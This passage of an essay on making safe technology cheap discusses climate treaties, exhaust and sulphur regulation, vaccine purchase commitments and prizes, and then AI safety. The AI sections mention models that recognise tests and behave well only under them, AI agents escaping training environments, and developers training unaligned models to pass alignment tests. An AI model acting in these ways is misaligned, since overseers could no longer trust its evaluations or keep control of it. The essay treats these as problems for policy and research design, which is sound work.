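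Low prices can help in this kind of conflict because customers can act without waiting for a law. Coal and gas companies in Pakistan had little chance to stop people from putting panels on their own roofs. Large solar and wind farms are easier to block because they need permits and grid connections. Low prices also create new interest groups. In 2025 the Texas Senate passed bills to restrict wind and solar projects, but they died in the House after opposition from business groups and from landowners who earn rent from the projects.

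A government can also compensate those who lose from climate policy. Germany's 2020 law to end coal power came with up to €40 billion for coal regions and more than €4 billion for plant operators. This spending makes sense if the main obstacle is opposition at home. Free-rider theory doesn't justify it, because the payments don't stop other countries from benefiting from Germany's emissions cuts.

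### Treaties that pay for technology

Countries could also negotiate over the technology instead of emissions. In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), Barrett found that a treaty to develop a clean technology generally does no better than a treaty to cut emissions, because countries still have to adopt the technology once it exists. In the ten-country example, a stable treaty would still have only two members even if research cut c from 11 to 3, and countries that foresee this will not pay much for the research. Barrett's exception is a technology that becomes more attractive as more countries use it, since adoption can then spread without enforcement.

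Michael Hoel and Aart de Zeeuw reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?* (2010). Barrett had treated the cost of adopting the technology as fixed. In Hoel and de Zeeuw's model, that cost falls as countries spend more on research, so a coalition can fund enough research to make adoption worthwhile for outsiders.

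Suppose research costing 60 would lower c to 1. All ten countries would then cut emissions, and each would gain 19 before paying for the research. Four countries could split the bill at 15 each and come out 4 ahead. If one of them left, the other three would have to pay 20 each for a gain of 19, so they would drop the project, and the country that left would lose its gain of 4. A coalition of four is therefore stable, and it is enough to get all ten countries to cut. The total gain after paying for the research is 130, compared with 54 from the best stable treaty to cut emissions when c is 11.

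Solar power roughly followed this course, except that the countries that funded it early acted without a treaty, for their own industrial and strategic reasons. The closest thing to an agreement on research was Mission Innovation, which about 20 governments launched alongside the Paris conference in 2015. They promised to double their spending on clean energy research within five years, but it rose by less than that.

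Climate treaties may still have helped indirectly. The European Union's 2001 directive on renewable electricity listed meeting the Kyoto targets sooner among its benefits, and German politicians could defend their solar subsidies partly on those grounds. Kyoto also let industrial countries earn credits by paying for emissions cuts in developing ones, which helped finance Chinese wind farms but very few solar plants. UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with encouraging renewables and lowering projected warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

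The timing suggests that treaties don't deserve much of the credit for solar power. Japan's research programme and Germany's first feed-in law, passed in 1990, came before any climate treaty. Solar module prices had already fallen about 70% from their 2010 level when governments met in Paris. Kyoto probably made European subsidies easier to defend, but governments would have had industrial motives for them without it.

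Treaties may matter more for the emissions that cheap electricity does not reduce. Clean cement does the same job as ordinary cement and costs more, so it has no early market like the ones satellites and calculators gave solar cells. Its makers need governments to require it or pay for it, and a government that does so alone exposes its own industry to cheaper imports.

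## Can regulation force industry to make the safe option affordable?

Governments sometimes require a safe product before anyone can make it cheaply. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) describes technology-forcing regulation as legislation meant to force industry to solve a technical problem, and gives the US Clean Air Act of 1970 as an example. That law worked well on car exhaust. California tried something similar with electric cars in 1990, but had to scale back its effort for two decades.

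### How prices and rules steer invention

In 1932 the economist John Hicks suggested that when something becomes expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. He was writing about labour, but the idea, now called induced innovation, also applies to fuel and pollution. A legal limit on exhaust emissions works like a very high price on every gram above the limit.

In the theory of directed technical change, which Daron Acemoglu developed from the late 1990s, researchers choose to improve either a dirty technology or a clean one, depending on which they expect to be more profitable. The dirty technology usually has more customers and more past research to build on, so it keeps improving. Acemoglu and three colleagues showed in 2012 that a temporary policy can shift research to the clean technology if the two products are close substitutes. Once the clean technology is ahead, researchers keep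 working on it without the policy. If the products are poor substitutes, the policy may have to be permanent.

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested how energy prices affected American patents from 1970 to 1994. He found that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increased energy technologies' share of patents by about 3.5%, and more than half of that increase came within five years. At that rate, doubling the price of energy would increase their share by only about 27%. The quality of existing knowledge, measured by how often later patents cited earlier ones, also had a strong effect.

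Car companies seem to respond more. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues, 2016) compared patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars with patents on combustion engines in 80 countries. Firms facing 10% higher fuel prices filed about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms that had mostly worked on combustion engines tended to keep doing so. In the study's simulations, fuel prices had to rise by about 40% for clean technology to overtake dirty technology within 15 years.

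Few governments would survive a 40% rise in fuel prices, which is one reason they prefer standards to raising prices. Standards can also have large effects. Dugoua found that patents on CFC substitutes more than doubled after the Montreal Protocol. But some of the extra research may displace other work. *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* found that the overall rate of innovation in air conditioners and water heaters did not depend on energy prices or regulation, though higher prices did steer innovation towards saving energy in some products.

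### Does regulation pay for itself?

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules can make firms more competitive by pushing managers to find savings they had overlooked. Economists now distinguish the weak version of this Porter hypothesis, that regulation leads firms to innovate, from the strong version, that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying.

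There is decent evidence for the weak version. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that when an American industry's pollution-control costs rose by 1%, its research spending later rose by about 0.15%. But they found no clear increase in patents, so some of that money may have gone into adapting equipment rather than inventing anything.

The evidence for the strong version is weaker. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson compared American factories under stricter and looser air-quality rules between 1972 and 1993, and estimated that the stricter rules reduced the productivity of polluting plants by almost 5%. There are exceptions. For example, Eli Berman and Linda Bui found that oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive under very strict rules, while refineries elsewhere in the country became less productive.

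The argument here depends only on the weak version. If the strong version were generally true, the safe option would already save firms money, and they would need advice more than regulation. A technology-forcing rule can be worthwhile even if it costs the regulated firms money, as long as it leads to a product cheap enough for others to adopt.

### The catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. Congress chose 90% based on an estimate of the cut needed to make city air healthy. No car then on sale came close to meeting the requirement. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles" (quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a campaigners' collection of industry predictions).

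Engineers could build on the catalytic converter for cars that Eugene Houdry had patented in the 1950s. In a converter, exhaust passes over a thin layer of precious metal, usually platinum and palladium, which turns carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Lead in petrol ruined the metal, so the EPA ordered large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974.

Carmakers could ask for one extra year to meet the limits if they had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused in May 1972. An appeals court told him to reconsider, partly because no car had yet been driven 50,000 miles and still met the limits. The judges also thought a mistaken refusal could harm the economy far more than a year's delay would harm the air. In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the year but set interim limits, strictest in California,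 that were hard to meet without a catalytic converter. About 85% of new American cars had one in the 1975 model year.

| Pollutant | Limit meant by Congress (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

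Nitrogen oxides took longest to control because the catalyst has to remove oxygen from them while adding it to the other two pollutants. A "three-way" converter can do both at once, but only if the engine mixes air and fuel in almost exactly the right ratio. That became practical when Bosch developed an oxygen sensor for the exhaust, and Volvo sold cars with the complete system in California from the 1977 model year. Japan copied the American limit for nitrogen oxides and enforced it in 1978, sixteen years before the United States did. Japanese cars were smaller, which made the limit easier to meet, but chemistry evidently doesn't explain all of the American delay.

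The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the new emission equipment on 1975 models cost roughly $120 a car, when a new car sold for about $5,000. Electronic controls and three-way converters added several hundred dollars by 1981. Converters also let engineers tune engines for fuel economy again, after several years of reducing emissions in ways that made cars run badly. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970, though much of that improvement came from later rules. Other countries could then require a device that already worked, as the European Community did from 1992.

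### Sulphur scrubbers, by order and by permit

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's smoke, usually by spraying the smoke with a mixture of limestone and water. In 1971 the EPA limited emissions from new coal plants, but a plant could comply by burning low-sulphur coal. A 1979 rule ended that option by requiring new plants to remove 70–90% of the sulphur whatever coal they burned, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. Eastern mining states, whose high-sulphur coal would otherwise have lost customers, supported the rule.

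Early scrubbers clogged and corroded. With a guaranteed market, manufacturers fixed these problems, and the capital cost of a scrubber fell by about half between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. But the rule gave nobody a reason to remove more than the required share of sulphur. *Lessons From Patents*, a review by Popp, cites his finding that inventions patented before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run without making them remove more sulphur.

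The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act replaced much of this with tradable permits. The government capped total emissions from power stations, and each plant needed a permit for every ton it emitted. Suppose a plant would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber, and permits cost $150 a ton. A scrubber that removes 95% instead of 90% would save the plant 5,000 permits a year, worth $750,000. Under the 1979 rule, the plant would have saved no money by making the same improvement. Popp found that inventions patented after 1990 did increase the share of sulphur that scrubbers removed.

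Forecasts of permit prices had ranged from several hundred dollars a ton to well over $1,000, but in the mid-1990s permits mostly traded between about $70 and $150. Cheaper rail freight contributed more to this than new scrubber technology did. Railways had cut their rates after deregulation, so many plants could switch to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, and the permit system let them count that switch. There were fewer scrubber patents after 1990 than before. Permits therefore look better for cutting pollution cheaply with whatever is available, while a mandate does more to develop one particular device, which is an advantage only if the regulator has picked the right one.

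### California's electric-car mandate

California had its own exhaust rules before the federal government did, so federal law lets it set stricter standards if the EPA grants a waiver, and other states are allowed to copy those standards. In 1990, a few months after General Motors showed an electric prototype, California's Air Resources Board ordered the largest carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles.

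| Year of decision | What carmakers had to sell |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 2% zero-emission vehicles in 1998, 5% in 2001, 10% in 2003 |
| 1996 | Nothing until 2003, then 10% |
| 2001 | 10% in 2003, but very clean petrol cars and hybrids could supply most of it |
| 2003 | As one way to comply, 250 fuel-cell cars in total by 2008 |
| 2012 | About 15% zero-emission and plug-in vehicles by 2025 |
| 2022 | 35% in 2026, 68% in 2030, 100% in 2035 |

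Batteries were the weak point. In 1995 a panel of independent experts told the board that advanced batteries would not be ready for 1998. General Motors' EV1 used lead-acid batteries at first and went well under 100 miles on a charge. The company leased about 1,100 of the cars, then recalled them and crushed most. Carmakers also sued, and in 2002 a federal judge blocked the 2001 version of the rule.

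The mandate became useful again once camcorders and laptops had given lithium-ion batteries a market. Carmakers that sold too few electric cars could buy credits from those that sold more. Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million, in early 2013, but would have made a loss without the $68 million it earned from these credits. By 2024 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were electric or plug-in hybrid. The mandate kept some engineers in work and one important company in business, but it did not make batteries cheap in the 1990s. Federal tax credits and Chinese factories later did more to lower their price.

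California cannot currently enforce the 2022 targets. In June 2025 President Trump signed a congressional resolution cancelling the waiver for them, and California and ten other states sued. A year later the EPA reclassified four older waivers, some dating from 2009, as "rules" so that Congress could overturn them too. California sued again, and on 2 September 2026 a federal court ordered the EPA to restore the waivers' earlier status while the case continues, according to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air*. Carmakers now have to plan their 2035 models without knowing how either lawsuit will end.

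### When does a deadline work?

The car-exhaust limits were easy to check because they were set in grams per mile. An inspector could put a car on rollers, run it through a fixed driving cycle and measure its emissions. Even so, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised the test and turned the pollution controls down in normal driving. Regulators found out because independent researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road.

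A deadline also has to be believable, and severe penalties do not guarantee that. The 1970 law set a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits, more than twice the price of a typical car. Enforcing it would have shut down General Motors, so everyone expected the government to back down. Countries in Barrett's model similarly would not carry out a threat that hurt themselves. The interim limits of 1973 were less ambitious but far more believable.

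If regulators postpone a deadline whenever the technology isn't ready, firms have a reason not to develop it. Suppose each of three carmakers can develop a converter for 10. If nobody has one, the regulator postpones the rule and nobody loses anything. If somebody has one, the rule takes effect and any carmaker without one loses 50. A carmaker that expects the other two to hold back therefore saves 10 by holding back too. But suppose an outside supplier has a chance p of proving that a converter works. Holding back then means an expected loss of 50p, even if the other two also hold back, so a carmaker is better off spending the 10 if p is above 20%.

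A California law made exhaust devices compulsory once the state had approved at least two. The carmakers said they could not be ready before the 1967 model year. In June 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which triggered the requirement, and within weeks the carmakers announced that they could meet the 1966 deadline with their own designs. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused them of having agreed for years to hold back pollution controls, a charge they settled without admitting guilt. In the 1970s Engelhard, which refined precious metals, and Corning, which made the ceramic core, stood to sell millions of catalytic converters if the 1975 emission limits held. Honda built an engine that met those limits without a converter.

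The regulator then has to distinguish a firm that cannot comply from one that does not want to. The EPA had its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and tested Honda's engine there in late 1972. It still lost in court because it had to predict how converters would perform at 50,000 miles from tests on cars that had not driven that far. In 1995, by contrast, California's board consulted battery experts, concluded that the carmakers were largely right, and gave way, which was embarrassing but probably correct.

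### What AI law requires so far

The AI laws now in force in the United States and the European Union mostly require companies to describe their precautions, follow them and report failures. None requires a level of safety that developers could reach only by inventing new methods.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lets each company define how much risk it will accept. California's law on frontier (the most advanced) models, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. In explaining how it meets both sets of rules, OpenAI (2026) says that some of its internal practices already go beyond what the law requires. If this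 is accurate, the law is not forcing this leading company to develop new technology in those areas.

Illinois went a step further in July 2026. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York required at the time, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors check whether a company has complied with its own standards. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily. The largest penalty is $3 million, or 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. That may be too small to change a company's plans, whereas the 1970 fine was too big to impose. A failed audit would also hurt a company's reputation, however.

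The date is uncertain too. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported in December that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law. A bill before the House would originally have stopped states from imposing new audit duties, but its sponsors are rewriting it to preserve stronger state laws, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

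The most demanding standard is one that OpenAI proposed for itself. On 28 September 2026, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, which industries such as nuclear power and aviation use, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

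*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes what OpenAI's guidelines for safe training would involve. A colleague who did not write the safety case must write a dissent that looks for flaws in it. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alarm in time, and the company publishes its findings after a serious incident. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines cover only training, not the use of finished models.

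Companies could adopt nearly all of these procedures today, though doing so would take some time. Nobody can yet write a safety case for an advanced AI system as rigorous as one for a nuclear plant, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list of procedures but doubts that completing all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A law that made a rigorous safety case a condition of training would be technology-forcing in the full sense, but OpenAI's guidelines apply only to OpenAI, which can drop them at any time.

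On 30 November OpenAI proposed rules closer to the exhaust limits. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, starting with their ability to reliably monitor what a model does. The company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own training pause in September as a reason for common standards. DuPont backed international limits on CFCs in 1986 for a similar reason. The proposal does not yet set a numerical threshold that a model could pass or fail.

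Finding that figure will be harder than it was for exhaust. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, because a model that behaves well only under test creates the same problem as Volkswagen's software, even if nobody programmed it to deceive. Regulators could begin with narrower requirements that outsiders can check, such as how often a monitoring system catches planted misbehaviour, or whether a hired team can break out of the closed environment where a model trains.

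Some suppliers would also stand to gain from those requirements. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia, the chipmaker, had just released a platform meant to keep AI agents from escaping such environments. Like Engelhard, such a company could show a regulator that a limit is achievable while developers insist it is not. This is less likely for alignment itself, because an outside firm cannot add it to a finished model the way Engelhard added converters to cars. The people best able to judge whether a stricter alignment standard is feasible mostly work for the companies that would have to meet it.

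## Can prizes and purchase commitments make a safe technology cheap?

The 1970 car-exhaust law threatened carmakers with fines if they failed to build cleaner cars. Governments, charities and companies can instead offer money for success. Such offers probably helped a vaccine reach poor countries sooner, and they brought a more efficient refrigerator to market. It would be harder to buy alignment this way, because a developer could pass any existing test for it by training a model for that test.

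### Push and pull funding

Push funding, such as a grant to a laboratory, pays for research, while pull funding, such as a prize, pays for results. Germany's feed-in tariff was pull funding because it paid only for solar electricity that reached the grid. Grant-makers have to pick promising projects, although the researchers usually know more about each project's chances. A prize leaves that judgement to the researchers, but it doesn't help those who can't afford to work unpaid until they win. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, therefore recommend pull funding as a supplement to grants.

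An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists or is produced at scale, to buy or subsidise it if it meets a stated specification. It is mainly meant to solve what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a vaccine factory costs $120 million and can then make 50 million doses at $1 each. The doses are worth $5 each to the buyer, so the factory is worth building. But once it exists, the company has already spent the $120 million and will accept any price above $1. If the two sides split the difference at $3, the company makes $100 million over its running costs, which is $20 million less than it spent on the factory. A company that foresees this won't build the factory, or will build a smaller one.

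A promise made in advance prevents the buyer from bargaining the price down later. But if the sponsor only adds a subsidy to each dose, a company with no competitors can build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, though more slowly. Kremer and his co-authors therefore favour tying the money to how much capacity a company promises to build.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it was too expensive for those countries and designed for the strains common in rich ones. Companies were already running late-stage trials of vaccines for the other strains.

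That year Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy such vaccines. Gavi, an international alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009 for 73 countries and expected them to need 200 million doses a year.

A company that promised 30 million doses a year for ten years, or 15% of the expected need, got 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The fund paid this as a subsidy of $3.50 a dose on top of a basic price of at most $3.50, so the company earned up to $7 a dose at first. The subsidy ran out after about 64 million of the 300 million promised doses, and the company could charge no more than $3.50 for the rest. Its average price over the whole contract was therefore at most $4.25 a dose.

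GSK and Pfizer each signed a contract for 30 million doses a year in March 2010. By 2018 they had signed five more contracts between them, bringing the total to 1.65 billion doses through 2027, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019.

| Year | Doses bought (millions) | Pfizer's price without the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 | $3.50 |
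| 2012 | 58 | $3.50 |
| 2014 | 100 | $3.30 |
| 2016 | 164 | $3.30 |
| 2018 | 149 | $2.95 |
| 2019 | 161 | $2.90 |

The last two prices are for four-dose vials. Purchases fell to 139 million doses in 2020, according to Precision Vaccinations (2021). That brings the total since 2010 to about 1.16 billion. The $1.5 billion fund covered only a small part of the bill. In 2019 Gavi sent $448 million to UNICEF, which places the orders, and $74 million of that came from the fund.

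### Did it speed up supply, and did it overpay?

The sponsors wanted to speed up research as well as supply. The final evaluation on Gavi's website found no evidence that the commitment accelerated work on new vaccines, though it did encourage companies to develop multi-dose vials, which cut costs. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the sponsors chose the wrong disease for speeding up research, because a vaccine already existed and manufacturers were developing others.

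There is a better case that the commitment sped up supply. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. In Gavi's countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

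That estimate rests on a single comparison, and its authors helped design the scheme. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of their paper, calls further checks on the estimates an obvious next step. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, an earlier study, also found that uptake of the pneumococcal vaccine was faster than for two other vaccines. It did not attribute this to the commitment alone, since the World Health Organization had strongly recommended the vaccine and Gavi had other programmes to introduce it. The commitment probably brought supply forward, but perhaps by less than five years.

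The commitment did not prevent shortages. MSF reports that supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. GSK and Pfizer had built only as much capacity as their contracts required, and Gavi had based those contracts on forecasts that turned out too low. The final evaluation criticises Gavi's forecasts for being too optimistic, which seems fair for the later years, since purchases never reached 200 million doses.

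MSF also thinks the sponsors paid too much. The sponsors set the $3.50 ceiling without knowing what the vaccine cost to make, and 82% of the fund went to two large companies. The Serum Institute of India, which planned to charge about $2 a dose, qualified only as the scheme was ending and received 5% of the fund.

Kremer and his co-authors reply that underpaying was a more dangerous mistake than overpaying. Suppose a dose brings health benefits worth $40. Cutting the price from $3.50 to $2 saves $1.50 per dose, but if the companies then refuse to take part, the sponsors lose a net benefit of $38 per dose. The cut is a mistake if the chance of refusal is above about 4%. They reach the same 4% with a more detailed calculation, though they say the figure is sensitive to how donors would otherwise use the savings.

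They also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both stayed in the scheme as prices fell. So the sponsors probably overpaid, though in 2009 they could not have known by how much. The price was still far below the $12 or more that poorer countries in the Americas paid outside the scheme.

### The refrigerator contest

In the early 1990s American refrigerator makers had to stop using CFCs, and the available substitutes seemed likely to make refrigerators use more electricity. A group of 24 electricity companies put up $30 million as the prize in a contest for a model that avoided both problems. *Super Efficient Refrigerators*, by Feist, Farhang and colleagues, describes the contest from the organisers' side.

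The winning refrigerator had to contain no CFCs and use at least 25% less electricity than the 1993 federal standard allowed. Its wholesale price could be no higher than that of the maker's comparable model. Fourteen companies submitted proposals, and Whirlpool beat Frigidaire in the final round in June 1993. Whirlpool would receive the money only as its refrigerators sold in the sponsors' areas. About $27 million was set aside for some 250,000 refrigerators, or roughly $108 each.

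Whirlpool met the specification. Its first model used 29.7% less electricity than the standard allowed and went on sale in 1994, well before the deadline for giving up CFCs. A Whirlpool employee said the company already had many of the technologies in development but put them into production much earlier because of the contest.

The specification left out several things that mattered:

- It did not limit what shops could charge. Some dealers told Lee and Conger, in *Market Transformation*, that the model cost $150 to $400 more than a comparable one. The two evaluators estimated that each extra $100 cut its share of sales by about 10 percentage points, from about 30% at no extra cost.
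- It allowed any capacity from 15 to 26 cubic feet. Both finalists chose large models, where they could save the most electricity. One competitor said the winning model served such a small niche that his company didn't need to respond.
- It ruled out CFCs but not their replacements. Whirlpool used HFC-134a as the refrigerant and an HCFC to make the foam, so the model still contained a strong greenhouse gas and a chemical that does some damage to ozone.

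Whirlpool also sold a nearly identical refrigerator in the rest of the country, where it got no subsidy. It stopped because too few people bought the refrigerator, probably due to the $1,500 price, according to BuildingGreen's *Whirlpool Discontinues "Energy-Wise" Refigerators*. The contest therefore didn't make the technology cheap enough to sell widely without a subsidy.

In mid-1993 no major manufacturer made a refrigerator that used 25% less electricity than the standard allowed. By January 1996 buyers could choose from more than 75 such models without CFCs. Lee and Conger think the contest contributed to this, but they found that average efficiency improved no faster after the contest than before the 1993 standard. The contest may have had more effect through regulation. Lee and Conger report one participant's account that negotiators of the next federal standard cited Whirlpool's model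 as evidence that an efficient refrigerator without CFCs was affordable. As with the independent exhaust-device makers in California, one company's success made it harder for the others to call a stricter rule impossible.

### Frontier and the price of removing carbon

In 2022 the payments company Stripe joined with Alphabet, Meta, Shopify and McKinsey to launch Frontier, a scheme in which they promised to spend $925 million by 2030 on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Later members raised the total above $1 billion. Under Frontier's specification, suppliers must store the carbon for more than 1,000 years and have a plausible path to a price below $100 a tonne and to removing at least half a billion tonnes a year.

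Frontier pays some young companies in advance, often $500,000 each, which is closer to push funding. Larger suppliers get contracts that pay on delivery. In the first of these, in 2023, Frontier agreed to pay Charm Industrial $53 million to remove 112,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about $473 a tonne. Charm turns plant waste into oil and pumps it underground. A later contract with CO280, which plans to capture carbon dioxide at paper mills, pays about $214 a tonne. The lower price doesn't show that Charm's method got cheaper, because the two companies use different methods.

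By the end of 2025 Frontier's members had signed contracts worth more than $500 million to remove well over a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but suppliers had delivered only a small fraction of that. Most prices were still several times the target of $100 a tonne. The target is only a forecast when a supplier signs, so Frontier can buy from a company that never reaches it.

Measurement is difficult too. One supplier, Lithos, spreads crushed basalt on farmland, where it reacts with rainwater and binds carbon dioxide. No meter can record the amount, so scientists have to estimate it from soil samples and models of what happens to the water downstream. Frontier can refuse to pay for unverified tonnes, but it still has to decide which estimates to trust.

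Its suppliers also need customers after 2030. Like the makers of clean cement, they may find few unless governments require the product or pay for it, no matter how much the price falls.

### Prizes and grants for alignment

Most public money for alignment research is push funding. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The project's partners include governments, charities and AI companies. By February 2026, new money from OpenAI and Microsoft had helped the fund grow to about £27 million, and it had chosen about 60 projects for its first grants. Few of those projects have had time to finish, so it is too early to judge the fund by its results.

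Prizes have been much smaller. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, offered prizes of up to $50,000 for ideas on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. None solved the problem. The judges paid for promising ideas, so the contest was partly a way to find talented researchers.

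The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched later that year, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Of the 99 entries, 11 won the lowest prize of $5,000, and none met the standard for a larger one. The sponsors therefore kept most of their money, which is an advantage of pull funding.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) proposes rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for major breakthroughs in AI safety, for example in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This seems to be among the closest published proposals to an advance market commitment for AI safety, but it is a prize, with no commitment to buy a product and no later price. It also doesn't specify how to recognise a breakthrough.

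A purchase commitment for alignment would also have to reward a technology that is far from being invented. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) find in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the best design depends strongly on the product's stage of development. The sponsors of the pneumococcal commitment could base their specification on vaccines already in trials, but nobody can describe a finished alignment method in similar detail.

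### Why a test of alignment is hard to write

The Alignment Research Center's own example shows why it is hard to award a prize by test score. An AI system guards a diamond, and people watch the diamond through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the system might detect this when the people don't. Researchers want to train the system to answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond is still there, but they can score its answers only when they know the truth themselves. A system that reports what it detects gets full marks on those cases, but so does one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. A sponsor who pays by the score would pay for both, although only the first would reveal the theft.

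A larger prize wouldn't remove the incentive to cheat on the test. Suppose the prize is 500, aligning a model costs 400, and training an unaligned model to pass the test costs 50. An honest developer makes 100 and a cheating one makes 450. Doubling the prize adds 500 to both profits, so cheating still pays 350 more.

Developers could get an unsafe model through a weak test without meaning to cheat. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models, a developer that tries 20 unsafe versions has a 64% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. Training directly on the test would raise the chance further. The risk was lower for vaccines because an infection doesn't change its behaviour during a clinical trial, as an AI model might if it recognises a test.

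For distant products, Kremer and his co-authors also suggest making the countries that receive them pay part of the price. If a vaccine meets the specification but doesn't suit a country's needs, the country won't buy it and the sponsor saves its money. This safeguard works less well for alignment, because customers may be no better than the sponsor at telling an aligned model from one that only seems aligned.

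A sponsor could start with a narrower problem whose answer the judges know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's inner workings or its training data, did not. A purchase commitment could pay for tools that find such planted objectives in models the toolmakers have never seen. It could also cap the extra cost of using the tools, as the vaccine contracts capped the later price. Independent judges would need to plant new objectives for each round and keep them secret, or companies would build tools that find only the old ones.

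A tool that passed every round might still miss objectives that arise by accident in ordinary training, which could be harder to find than planted ones. The sponsor could spread its payments over several years and stop them if researchers found that the tool had missed such an objective. Companies would then have a reason to care about more than passing the test, provided that someone else could discover the failure before it did serious harm.

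## What is the alignment tax, and how large is it now?

A safe option could replace an agreement between AI developers only if the alignment tax were low enough that each developer would accept it for its own reasons. Researchers have measured parts of this tax on current models. Depending on the method, safety training lowers a model's score on reasoning tests by anything from almost nothing to half. These figures all come from existing safety methods, and nobody has shown that those methods would reliably align a much more capable system.

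### From Yudkowsky to Christiano

According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea of an alignment tax came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and Paul Christiano popularised the term. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) wrote mainly about delay. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, could do most of the intellectual work that people do. He expected an aligned AGI to need extra code and testing, and thought its developers could not always do things the fastest way.

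His proposition, which the Alignment Forum reproduces, compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner. The other hurries where it can, but is careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. The careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore take at least three years if the reckless project took two, and at least eight if the reckless project took six. Even with that delay, its chance of producing an aligned system might be little more than 25%.

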